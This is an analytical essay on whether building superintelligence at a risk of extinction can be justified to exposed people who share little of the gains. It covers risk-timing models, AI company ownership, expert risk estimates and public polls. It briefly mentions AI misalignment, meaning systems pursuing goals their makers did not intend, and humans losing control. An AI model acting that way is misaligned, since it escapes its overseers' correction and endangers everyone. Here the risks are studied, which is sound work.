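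The risk a person could accept also depends on what other dangers they fear. Bostrom mentions a simpler model in which the only aim is humanity's survival. Waiting makes a launch safer but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases. The best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing by the same percentage each year as the yearly risk from those dangers. If the other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year and the AI risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should wait until the AI risk is just under 1 percent. A government that fears a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a war would launch when the AI risk reached about 9 percent, and an individual who cares only about his own remaining 40 years would launch at 19 percent in Bostrom's model.

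Safety research can therefore lead a company to launch too early. Suppose a new technique cuts the risk from 25 to 15 percent. A company willing to launch at 19 percent would now go ahead instead of waiting longer, even though that would still be far too early for humanity as a whole.

Private gain can widen the gap further, even for people who care about humanity. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model so far. He thinks there is a 1 percent chance that this is the model that threatens humanity. He cares a great deal about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as about his career. A 1 percent risk to humanity therefore matters less to him than a tenth of his career. Cancelling the project would damage his career more than that, so he goes ahead. Most of the harm from extinction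 would fall on other people, but he would bear the damage to his career himself. If he also believes that a competitor will deploy a similar model anyway, he has even less reason to stop.

If everybody gained equally, a selfish founder's willingness to bet his own life would be fairly good evidence that other people of his age and health should bet theirs. But it is weak evidence that people who stand to gain much less should do so.

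### When the gain is money

Economic models suggest that the richest people will not always be the most reckless. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should then keep using it as long as the value of a year of life, divided by yearly consumption, is below 10, the ratio of the growth to the risk. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000, so the figure is currently about 6, below the threshold.

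As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and extra money matters less to them. How long society should continue depends on how quickly these changes happen. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, society should continue for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. Jones also considers a common assumption under which the value of extra money falls faster and wellbeing has an upper limit. In that case, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57 percent richer and a total risk of 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the ratio is only 5 and society should not start under either assumption.

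In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble at the start. With an upper limit on what money can do for people, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7 percent, or less than 3 percent if the value of extra money falls faster still. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to between 25 and 30 percent, because longer life is a gain of the same kind as the loss and the limit does not apply to it.

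Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for higher living standards. If the well-being people can get from consumption has an upper limit, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years of theirs. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 2 percent yearly risk of death, the poorer person should accept the risk and the richer one should refuse it.

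As with Bostrom's argument, this assumes she gets the growth herself. In Jones's model, everyone gets the same increase. If her own consumption grew by 4 percent a year while the risk stayed at 2 percent, her ratio would be 2 and she should refuse as well.

Jones's results also suggest that another few billion dollars should matter little to a rational, selfish founder compared with dying. A founder with good reason to take large risks is more likely to want something he cannot already buy, such as a much longer life, power or a place in history. The unequal gains that matter most to his judgement may therefore be medical and political, and comparing fortunes could miss them.

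### The 97 percent and the 3 percent

In Bostrom's models, a chance that everyone dies counts much the same as the certain death of some people. He notes in a footnote that the risk of doom could be read more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. A reader of the online version pointed out that this seems to imply that if 1,400-year lives are worth a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, then it is also worth killing 97 percent of people to give such lives to the other 3 percent, a conclusion most people would find appalling.

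A defender could say that the second deal is worse because it singles out victims, so the reader supposed that a random draw picks the survivors. Everyone then has the same prospects under both deals. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the draw, since the survivors could have children, so if the draw is horrible, the gamble on extinction must be worse.

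Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would go up, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model leaves out distribution and the declining value of extra years, though his later models include some of these factors. He also thought there might be reasons to distinguish killing a random part of the population from allowing technological progress to continue. Finally, the draw would give people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

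The first of these answers is fair but incomplete. As the reader pointed out, launching at substantial risk is also optimal in the later models. In the timing model, for example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the launch comes when the risk is 32 percent. One could restate the puzzle with 32 percent of humanity in place of 97 percent.

The distinction between killing people and allowing progress is more promising, and Kantians would take it seriously. It applies better to a government that declines to ban AI than to a developer, who builds and launches the system. It also does not support the calculation, because if it matters who does what to whom, life expectancy cannot settle whether a launch is permissible.

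Bostrom's point about unequal outcomes also applies to the gains. Someone who objects to the draw because it gives a few people 1,400 years and kills the rest has some reason to object to a successful launch that gives a tenth of humanity 1,400 years and leaves everyone else with 40 years. The second inequality is much less bad, though, because nobody dies earlier than they otherwise would.

Jones acknowledges a similar limitation in his model, which treats the death of 10 percent of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction because each person has the same chance of dying either way. He notes that many people think the two are different, and that this could justify accepting less risk.

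### From life expectancy to consent

None of these models covers what anyone would agree to. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, and he points out that people risk death every day for lesser pleasures. This may well be true if the risk is small enough, but "some risk" could mean one in a million or one in two. The offer he describes also includes immortality for each person who accepts. People might answer very differently if the same risk came with only a one in a hundred chance of immortality, or with immortality for somebody else.

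In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that most people's preferences resemble Bostrom's calculations. He suspects that if you asked an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth taking for the prospect of a thousand-year life, she would think you were crazy for asking rather than name 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent. An advocate of the calculations could reply that people are confused about what is good for them. Häggström calls this paternalism. He does not reject all paternalism, but he rejects the kind that would risk everyone's life to give people something they have not asked for.

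The models also leave out some of what people want. A parent may want her children to grow up, and many people hope that humanity will continue after their own deaths. Bostrom discusses concern for family and friends, but thinks it may roughly cancel out because the young also want their parents to live. He leaves concern for future generations to later work. Another reader tested how much this could matter by assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent initial risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away, and people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

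Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but thinks its builders should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would largely answer the complaint that nobody was asked. It would do less for people with little chance of getting the cures, since a majority who expected to get them could outvote a minority who did not.

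Bostrom touched on consent in the online discussion, after Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis leaves no place for the patient's own preferences and lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that one can still study the trade-offs to help him choose. He said one can also work out the consequences of AI for different interests without deciding who ought to make the choice.

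This seems right, but it limits the surgery analogy, because a surgeon who calculates that an operation is worth the risk still has to ask the patient. The patient also risks only his own life, so his consent can be enough. A man with incurable cancer who accepts a 20 percent risk of extinction accepts it for the girl too, and she may have 60 years ahead of her and little chance of getting the cure.

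The calculations are more useful for the narrower kind of hypothetical consent in the objector's first premise, which depends on whether a person has sufficient reason to agree. Here they count against the objection, because if the girl would very probably get a far longer and healthier life, it is hard to argue that the terms are bad for her merely because a founder would also become immensely rich. But a gamble that is better than never building superintelligence may still be worse than building it later or more safely. Bostrom notes that if doctors could soon slow ageing by 90 percent without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people would live to see the launch.

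If she has no realistic chance of access, the analogy fits her situation poorly. She would face the same risk of dying on the operating table as everyone else, but the surgeon would repair only other people's hearts. She might still agree for their sake, but not to increase her own life expectancy.

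## Who gains from frontier AI and who is exposed

Whether the girl in Azerbaijan has a realistic chance of access is a factual question. The objection's third premise, that frontier AI gives many exposed people no adequate share of the gains, is also largely a factual question. People who accept this premise usually think the winners are shareholders, the leading countries or early users of AI. The evidence is best for shareholders, because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its main owners.

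### Who owns the companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Amazon then owned 14.6 percent of it and Google 13.4 percent, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The two companies had invested roughly $51 billion, and their shares were worth about $308 billion. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it could convert all of them into shares.

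Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, or 1.4 percent of the company, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, each stake is worth about $20 billion. Two companies and seven people therefore own roughly 30 to 40 percent of Anthropic, depending on whether one counts shares not yet issued, such as those from Amazon's notes.

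Anyone with a brokerage account could buy Anthropic shares once the company was listed, but the offering raised only $81.3 billion, about 5 percent of the company's value. Investors in the last private round, in May and June, paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share and were 41 percent ahead by November. Someone who bought at $83 paid a price that already reflected expected success, and will get a similar return only if Anthropic does even better than investors expect.

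Amazon and Google have many shareholders, including pension funds, so some of the gain reaches ordinary savers, in proportion to what they own. If the Anthropic stake raised Amazon's share price by 1 percent, a saver with $1,000 of Amazon stock would gain $10 and an investor with $100 million would gain $1 million. Most people in the world own no shares and would gain nothing this way.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, looks different on paper because a charity is one of its main owners. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation can also receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. By the end of 2025, its shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, and it gave about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI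 Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about $1 for every $4,000 it owned. That year may be an unfair test because it ended two months after the reorganisation, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to spend. But the girl benefits from the foundation's shares only when the foundation uses them to help her.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's promises. The company has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have committed to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story that ABC News carried. At the opening price, the fund's shares are worth about $70 billion, or $9 per person worldwide, and a founder who gave away 80 percent would still have about $4 billion.

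Anthropic separates ownership from control more than one might expect. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares, describes several classes of stock. Amazon and Google hold a class without votes. The co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters but no right to any money. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the terms as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree.

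Anthropic's largest outside shareholders benefit without having a formal say, while its founders benefit, make decisions and share the risk. Amazon and Google have other kinds of influence, however. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon on computing over the next several years, regardless of how much it uses. Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft also brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

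Unlike most companies, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. If its models could cause human extinction, those people include everyone, including the girl. But this duty does not entitle her to a vote or a payment, and experts told the Associated Press that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society.

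### Money received and money expected

Most of these fortunes depend on expected future earnings. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its $1.5 trillion market value is about 22 times what it would take in over a year at that quarter's rate. Mowshowitz cites an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent for the quarter, which would make the adjusted operating profit a little under $2 billion. Buyers at that valuation are paying almost entirely for what they think the company will earn later.

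Amazon's accounts for January to September 2026 show $62.9 billion in gains from its private investments. Lichtenberg attributes most of that to Anthropic, but recording a gain does not bring in cash. Microsoft's income from OpenAI is more tangible. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that it came to $10 billion in the quarter to the end of September, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue and more than the company earned from either Xbox or search and advertising. That figure is revenue before the cost of the data centres that earn it.

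The distinction matters because a share price can collapse, and because today's gains, shared equally, would be small compared with the risk. Dividing all of Anthropic equally among eight billion people at the opening price would give each person about $190. A poor family would welcome the money, but it would hardly make up for a serious chance of death, so an equal division of today's gains would leave the girl's terms about as bad as before. The inequality that could defeat hypothetical consent is therefore mostly in gains that nobody has received yet.

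Share prices are also weak evidence about the risk. An investor would lose their money in an extinction whether they had put it into Anthropic or a soft drinks company, so the chance of extinction gives them little reason to prefer one over the other. The filing may not correct this. Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and understates the danger. He also thinks Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If he is right, investors are paying for the work that many people fear most.

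### What the leading countries get

Most of the companies that profit at each stage of frontier AI, from chips to computing to models, are American. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Anthropic listed, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft and five chip companies (Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC). All of these buyers are American except TSMC, which is Taiwanese. Much of the money circulates among these companies, since Anthropic pays Google and Amazon for computing, and they buy chips from some of the others.

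The United States can tax the profits, salaries and fortunes from frontier AI. Azerbaijan can tax its residents' spending on AI subscriptions, but not what Google earns in America by renting computers to Anthropic. The American government also has power over these companies that foreigners cannot get by buying shares. An investor in Baku who buys Anthropic shares gets the same return per share as an American in Boston, but cannot vote for the people who regulate the company.

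China is the other country people usually have in mind. Its developers compete partly by publishing models that anyone can download, so China is an odd example of a country keeping the gains to itself.

Living in a leading country does not reliably predict whether a person gains. An American translator who owns no shares and loses her clients to AI may end up worse off than a shareholder in a country with no AI companies. She benefits from her government's extra revenue only if the government spends some of it on people like her. The national figures are more useful for identifying who could change how the gains and risks are shared. The United States could do a great deal for people exposed to the risk if it taxed the gains heavily, but its government answers to its own voters, and most of the people exposed are not US voters.

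### Who uses AI

Adoption is uneven even inside the United States. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites census figures showing that 42 percent of American companies with at least 250 employees used AI in August 2026, up from 33 percent in January. The figure for all American businesses was 22 percent. More than 11,900 Anthropic customers each paid the company at least $100,000 over the previous year.

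But a person doesn't need $100,000 to use AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one in seven people alive, and many of them pay nothing. This is probably the best evidence against the third premise, because these users already benefit from AI whether or not they own shares.

The value to users is also easy to miss because it does not appear in company accounts. Suppose the average user pays nothing but would pay $5 a month rather than lose the service. Together, the users would gain $72 billion a year, more than Anthropic's revenue at its current rate.

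The gain to each user is still small compared with a risk of death. A gain of $5 a month adds up to $2,400 over 40 years. At Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of life, that would offset about a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing those 40 years. Some users gain far more, such as a patient who learns in time that a symptom is serious. Billions of people, perhaps including the girl, gain nothing directly because they do not use frontier AI.

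People who don't use frontier AI themselves might still gain from it indirectly. A company that cuts its costs with AI will pass some of the savings on to customers if it has competitors, and a clinic could use AI to see more patients. Downloadable models help too, because a hospital with suitable computers can keep using one even if the developer later raises its prices.

Openness may also add to the danger. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy researcher at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that open Chinese models are likely to answer whatever people ask, and wondered whether American companies would respond by loosening their own restrictions. If so, the same models that raise the girl's chance of access also raise the chance of catastrophe, and it is unclear whether she benefits overall.

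The gains could be largest in medicine, but so far they are mostly hoped for. Anthropic's page for investors says that AI, if managed well, could "bring cures for major diseases within reach". A drug can become cheap once other manufacturers are allowed to copy it, so a cure might eventually reach people who own nothing. A treatment that needs a modern hospital and regular monitoring would spread much more slowly.

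### What experts think could go wrong

In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed who is vulnerable to AI and how likely various harms are. They first answered in September 2025, then saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own in October and November. About four in five completed all three rounds.

The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

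| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The researchers did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and adding the numbers would not give it, because several risks could contribute to the same disaster.

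These figures are alarming, but most of them use a lower threshold for catastrophe than the objection does. The study counts a harm as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion or does comparable damage to something like democracy. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and $100 billion is less than the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic.

Estimates for larger disasters are much lower. The study compares its results with those of forecasting tournaments that used stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, and gave probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. It also cites a 2023 report on a tournament whose forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. The report predates today's systems.

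The estimates come from different groups of people, as well as from different questions. The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. But forecasters who have predicted elections well may not do as well with something that has never happened. It is hard to know which group to trust, so resting the objection on any single number seems unwise.

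About 79 percent of the panel came from Europe or North America. This need not bias the panel's estimates of how a model might behave, but its members may know less about what a disaster would do to a village in Azerbaijan.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The experts also used a five-point scale to rate how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. Users and affected members of the public usually scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 3 or 4, mainly because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Companies that supply computing and data usually scored 2.

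Responsibility scores mostly showed the opposite pattern. General-purpose developers and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, scored 4 or 5 on most risks, while affected members of the public scored 2 or 3. The researchers note that this gap is normal in aviation or medicine, where the public bears the danger and engineers and regulators are supposed to prevent it. Those industries have mandatory standards and liability to keep the responsible people careful, but the researchers think comparable rules for AI are missing or only beginning.

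The study's vulnerability ratings describe harms less severe than extinction, so they fit the objection less well than they first appear to. Amazon and Google, which supply computing, have gained a fortune on paper and belong to the least vulnerable group (though Google is also a developer). But the study defines vulnerability partly by how much an actor interacts with AI or depends on it. That makes sense for fraud or a cyberattack but very little sense for extinction, which would kill an engineer in a data centre as well as the girl.

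For those harms, the girl may be less vulnerable than many richer people. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and agriculture and manufacturing as less vulnerable. A cyberattack that empties bank accounts would hurt a Londoner with savings before it hurt a family that lives off its own land.

Companies have disclosed little about any of this. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of the world's largest listed companies and found that 32 of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk. Almost none mentioned concentration of power. Among general-purpose developers, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. The sample excluded developers that were not publicly listed at the time, and a company may work on a risk without writing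 about it. Still, the companies that profit are telling people little about the risks those people are supposed to have reason to accept.

### When a catastrophe spares some people

Everyone faces the same chance of dying in an extinction, although a child would lose more years of life than an old man. A smaller catastrophe might harm some people more than others. If AI helped someone release an engineered disease, people without hospitals or vaccines would probably die at higher rates. If AI disrupted trade, people in countries that import their food would go hungry first. A co-founder with $20 billion could pay for a remote house, a private doctor and several years of supplies, which could help him survive a smaller catastrophe but not extinction.

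This makes the mismatch worse in one respect. The girl gains less from AI than the founder even though extinction threatens them equally, and in a pandemic she may also face a greater risk than he does. If so, the founder can't truthfully reply that he accepts for himself every risk he imposes on her.

But the effect depends on the disaster, as the cyberattack shows. It is harder to say who would lose more if humans permanently lost control. The founder might, because he has a great deal of control to lose, but the girl has no more protection than he does from whatever comes afterward.

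Concentration of power is unusual because it could be a catastrophe that results from AI's success. The experts gave it an 18 percent chance of reaching their catastrophic level by 2030, and agreed that users are extremely vulnerable to it. One remarked that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". If a few companies or governments became powerful enough to ignore everyone else, the unequal gains would themselves be part of the harm. The girl could then be worse off even though the technology worked as its makers intended.

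### How much access would be enough?

To apply any of this to hypothetical consent, we need to know how likely the main benefits are to reach a given person. The life-expectancy calculation can show roughly how likely they would have to be. If x is the chance of extinction and success would raise a person's life expectancy from 40 years to Y, her access probability must exceed

x / (1 − x) × 40 / (Y − 40)

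The table gives the minimum for three levels of risk, using the same assumptions as before.

| Chance of extinction | 1,400 years | 1,400 years, discounted | 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.09% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 14% | 22% |
| 20% | 0.7% | 32% | 50% |

At a 3 percent risk, a person needs only about a one in twenty chance of access, even in the more cautious columns, and we can't confidently claim that most poor people have less than that. At 20 percent, a person needs between a one in three and a one in two chance, and it is hard to be confident that someone whose village has no clinic has that. The disagreement about the risk therefore matters as much to the third premise as the disagreement about who will gain.

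The ownership figures are a reasonable guide to who will be rich if AI succeeds, provided that property rights survive and governments do not tax the gains heavily. They are a much weaker guide to who will get the cures, and none of them gives the probability that a person will have access. One person in seven now uses ChatGPT every week, which shows how quickly a cheap digital service can spread. Cures may spread more slowly because treating one more patient may require a nurse, refrigeration and a road, while adding a chatbot user costs very little.

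The data support the third premise, at least for ownership, if an adequate share means a fair one. If it means a share that outweighs the risk, the premise may be true of the girl but false of a poor man in a city with a good public hospital, even though neither owns any stock.

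## What exposed people say about taking the risk

Figures on ownership and access help show the terms exposed people face. Since 2025, pollsters have also asked thousands of these people, in the United States and Australia, whether anyone should take this risk.

A survey answer is not actual consent, because saying no to a pollster does not stop anything. It is better evidence of hypothetical consent, but only of what a person would agree to, and the objector's first premise is about what a person has sufficient reason to agree to. Surveys are still relevant to that premise because they can reveal some of what a person cares about, which partly determines what she has reason to accept.

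### How much risk people would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports the survey question closest to the gamble itself. Half of 933 Australians said they would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

This answer would be strange if only life expectancy mattered, because at a 1 percent risk, someone with 40 years left would lose 0.4 years in expectation and gain almost 20. The offer may also be more generous than what frontier AI delivers, since Noetel describes benefits for people in general. So unless the respondents suspected that they would be left out, uneven gains can't be the main reason half of them refused. Uneven gains may matter more to the other half, some of whom might take the risk if everyone lived longer but refuse it if only the rich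 did.

In the same survey, 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 percent. In Bostrom's simplest model, someone with a life expectancy of 40 more years has about a 22 percent chance of dying during such a delay, so a selfish person who expected to live 1,400 years if AI succeeded should oppose it. Perhaps the Australians who support the delay do not believe that AI would give them such long lives. Or perhaps they care more about humanity's survival, which the model does not count, than about living to see the benefits.

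Such questions are meant to measure what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a person's Faust parameter, the highest extinction risk that the person would accept from continued AI development (discussed in Häggström, 2025, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*). Aaronson puts his own at 2 percent, reasoning that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. This reasoning does not depend on his getting a large share of the profits, so the girl in Azerbaijan could accept it too.

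Häggström says the highest risk he would accept is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits, though he does not give a figure. He compares the choice to a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, at a 1 percent risk of killing you and your family. AI could do much more good than that, but it also endangers eight billion people, and unlike the taxi passengers, they are not asked first.

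He also warns against applying a Faust parameter to one release at a time. If a 2 percent risk of extinction is acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next model and for every competitor's. If the risks are independent, extinction becomes more likely than not after 35 such releases. Someone who agrees to the risk of one release has not agreed to the combined risk of 35. To keep the total at 2 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06 percent. The total would grow more slowly if the releases shared a source of danger, because a few safe releases would then be some evidence that the next one is safe.

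Repeated releases can also make the mismatch worse. A founder could enjoy the profits from 34 successful releases before the 35th killed him, while someone with no access to the benefits would have run the same risks and received nothing.

### Slow down or stop?

American pollsters usually ask how fast AI should be developed rather than what probability of catastrophe people would accept. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, which is a reason to compare its results with other polls.

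Few people in those polls also want AI to advance faster. In a February survey of 5,119 adults, 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In an October poll, the figures were 64 and 8 percent (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Later that month, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

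It is less clear that most people want to stop. The Future of Life Institute found 64 percent support for an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. But the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options, and 30 percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 percent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Opinion may have changed in the year after the institute's poll, but many people who support a pause may prefer slowing down when given that option.

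Someone who wants AI to slow down might accept the risk if the odds were better. For hypothetical consent, her answer is therefore closer to asking for better terms than to refusing outright, but a developer cannot count it as agreement to the present terms.

### Who people expect to gain

The progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports a survey of 1,533 American workers that the group ran with the polling company Ipsos in June. In the survey, 51 percent thought that widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives. Only 6 percent thought that most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and one in seven thought that nobody would benefit. Many workers thus seem to accept something like the objector's third premise, at least about their jobs, though they might answer differently about medicine.

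People also worry that AI will concentrate power. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the most widely supported reasons against advanced AI were human extinction, human enfeeblement and concentration of power. The institute also cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 74 percent of American adults were concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, compared with 37 percent who were concerned that it could end the human race.

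But people do not judge AI only by what they expect to get from it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40 percent of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31 percent expected one on themselves. So some people who expect to do reasonably well themselves still think AI will be bad for society. In Australia, the polling company Roy Morgan also found that people were less negative about AI's effect on them personally, although 61 percent still thought it created more problems for them than it solved.

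None of these surveys tested whether people would accept more risk if the gains were shared. A pollster could do so by offering the same risk to two random halves of a sample, telling one half that everyone would get the cures and the other that only people in rich countries would. If both halves gave the same answers, the uneven gains would be unlikely to explain people's refusals. If many more people accepted the first offer, the objector would have much better evidence than these polls provide.

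### Do the old and the poor want to hurry?

In every age group, between 61 and 65 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI is advancing too quickly. Bostrom argues that the old and the poor generally have more reason than other people to want superintelligence soon. If older Americans agreed with him, one would expect them to be less likely than younger ones to say AI is moving too fast.

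Their expectations differ more. The table shows the effect people expect AI to have on society over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026). The table leaves out people who expect equally good and bad effects.

| Age | Negative | Positive | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 17% | 12% |
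| 50–64 | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 35% | 15% | 21% |

The oldest group is the least negative, which supports Bostrom a little. But it is hardly more positive than the youngest group, and the clearest difference is that older people are less sure.

Young Americans use chatbots more than older Americans do but view AI more negatively. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) found that their excitement had dropped by June. Free access to a useful product evidently does not make people comfortable with where the technology is heading.

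Poorer workers also show little sign of wanting to hurry AI development. In a survey by Groundwork Collaborative and Ipsos, four in ten workers earning more than $100,000 said AI would help them and improve their jobs. Among those earning less than $50,000, more than one in five thought it would make their jobs worse, and another 10 percent thought it would replace them. According to census figures reported by AEI, an American think tank, 53 percent of AI users earning more than $150,000 say it makes them more productive, compared with 30 percent of those earning less than $25,000.

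These answers fit the earlier point about access. Someone who badly needs the benefits has little reason to hurry if she expects them to go to her employer. The answers don't refute Bostrom, who argues about what would be good for people if the benefits reached them. The pollsters asked about society and jobs, and a woman of 75 might want to hurry if she learned that AI would probably cure the disease that is killing her.

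### Experts and developers

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about some of the gains. The Next Web (2026) reports that 73 percent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23 percent of the public. Experts know more about the technology, but many earn their living from it, so their prospects may be a poor guide to other people's.

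*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison of American voters and AI experts. Both groups favoured regulation, but the voters thought risks to society as a whole were more likely and more serious than the experts did.

Yet the experts' own estimates are high enough to trouble many members of the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent. The median is five times the level of risk that half of the Australians refused, though the two surveys may not define a catastrophe the same way. Those Australians could accept a typical researcher's estimate and still reject the gamble.

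Some developers give higher figures. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent in 2023. Häggström suggests several reasons why people who believe this might build AI anyway. They may think that someone else will build it if they don't, or that humanity is safer if they build it first. They may also be overconfident about controlling AI, or be responding to commercial incentives. Only the commercial incentives come directly from unequal gains, so sharing the profits might leave much of the motivation to race in place.

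Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of some frontier companies now also call for a slowdown, which brings developers closer to the public on the pace of AI development. But 74 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most exposed people therefore probably won't take a developer's word that they would agree to the risk once they understood the benefits.

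### Why a poll cannot replace a veto

Even if a poll found that most people accepted the risk, some would still refuse it. Häggström describes the resulting dilemma for informed consent, which doctors normally seek from one patient at a time. Giving everyone a veto would stop any large engineering project that affects many people, just as it would stop driving, but without a veto, the project exposes some people to risk without their consent. He cites Hansson's view that an arrangement without a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

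Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent does not suit projects on this scale. He wants democratic consent instead, which he thinks would require elections in which AI risk was central to the campaigns and voters were well informed. As of August 2025, he saw neither condition being met.

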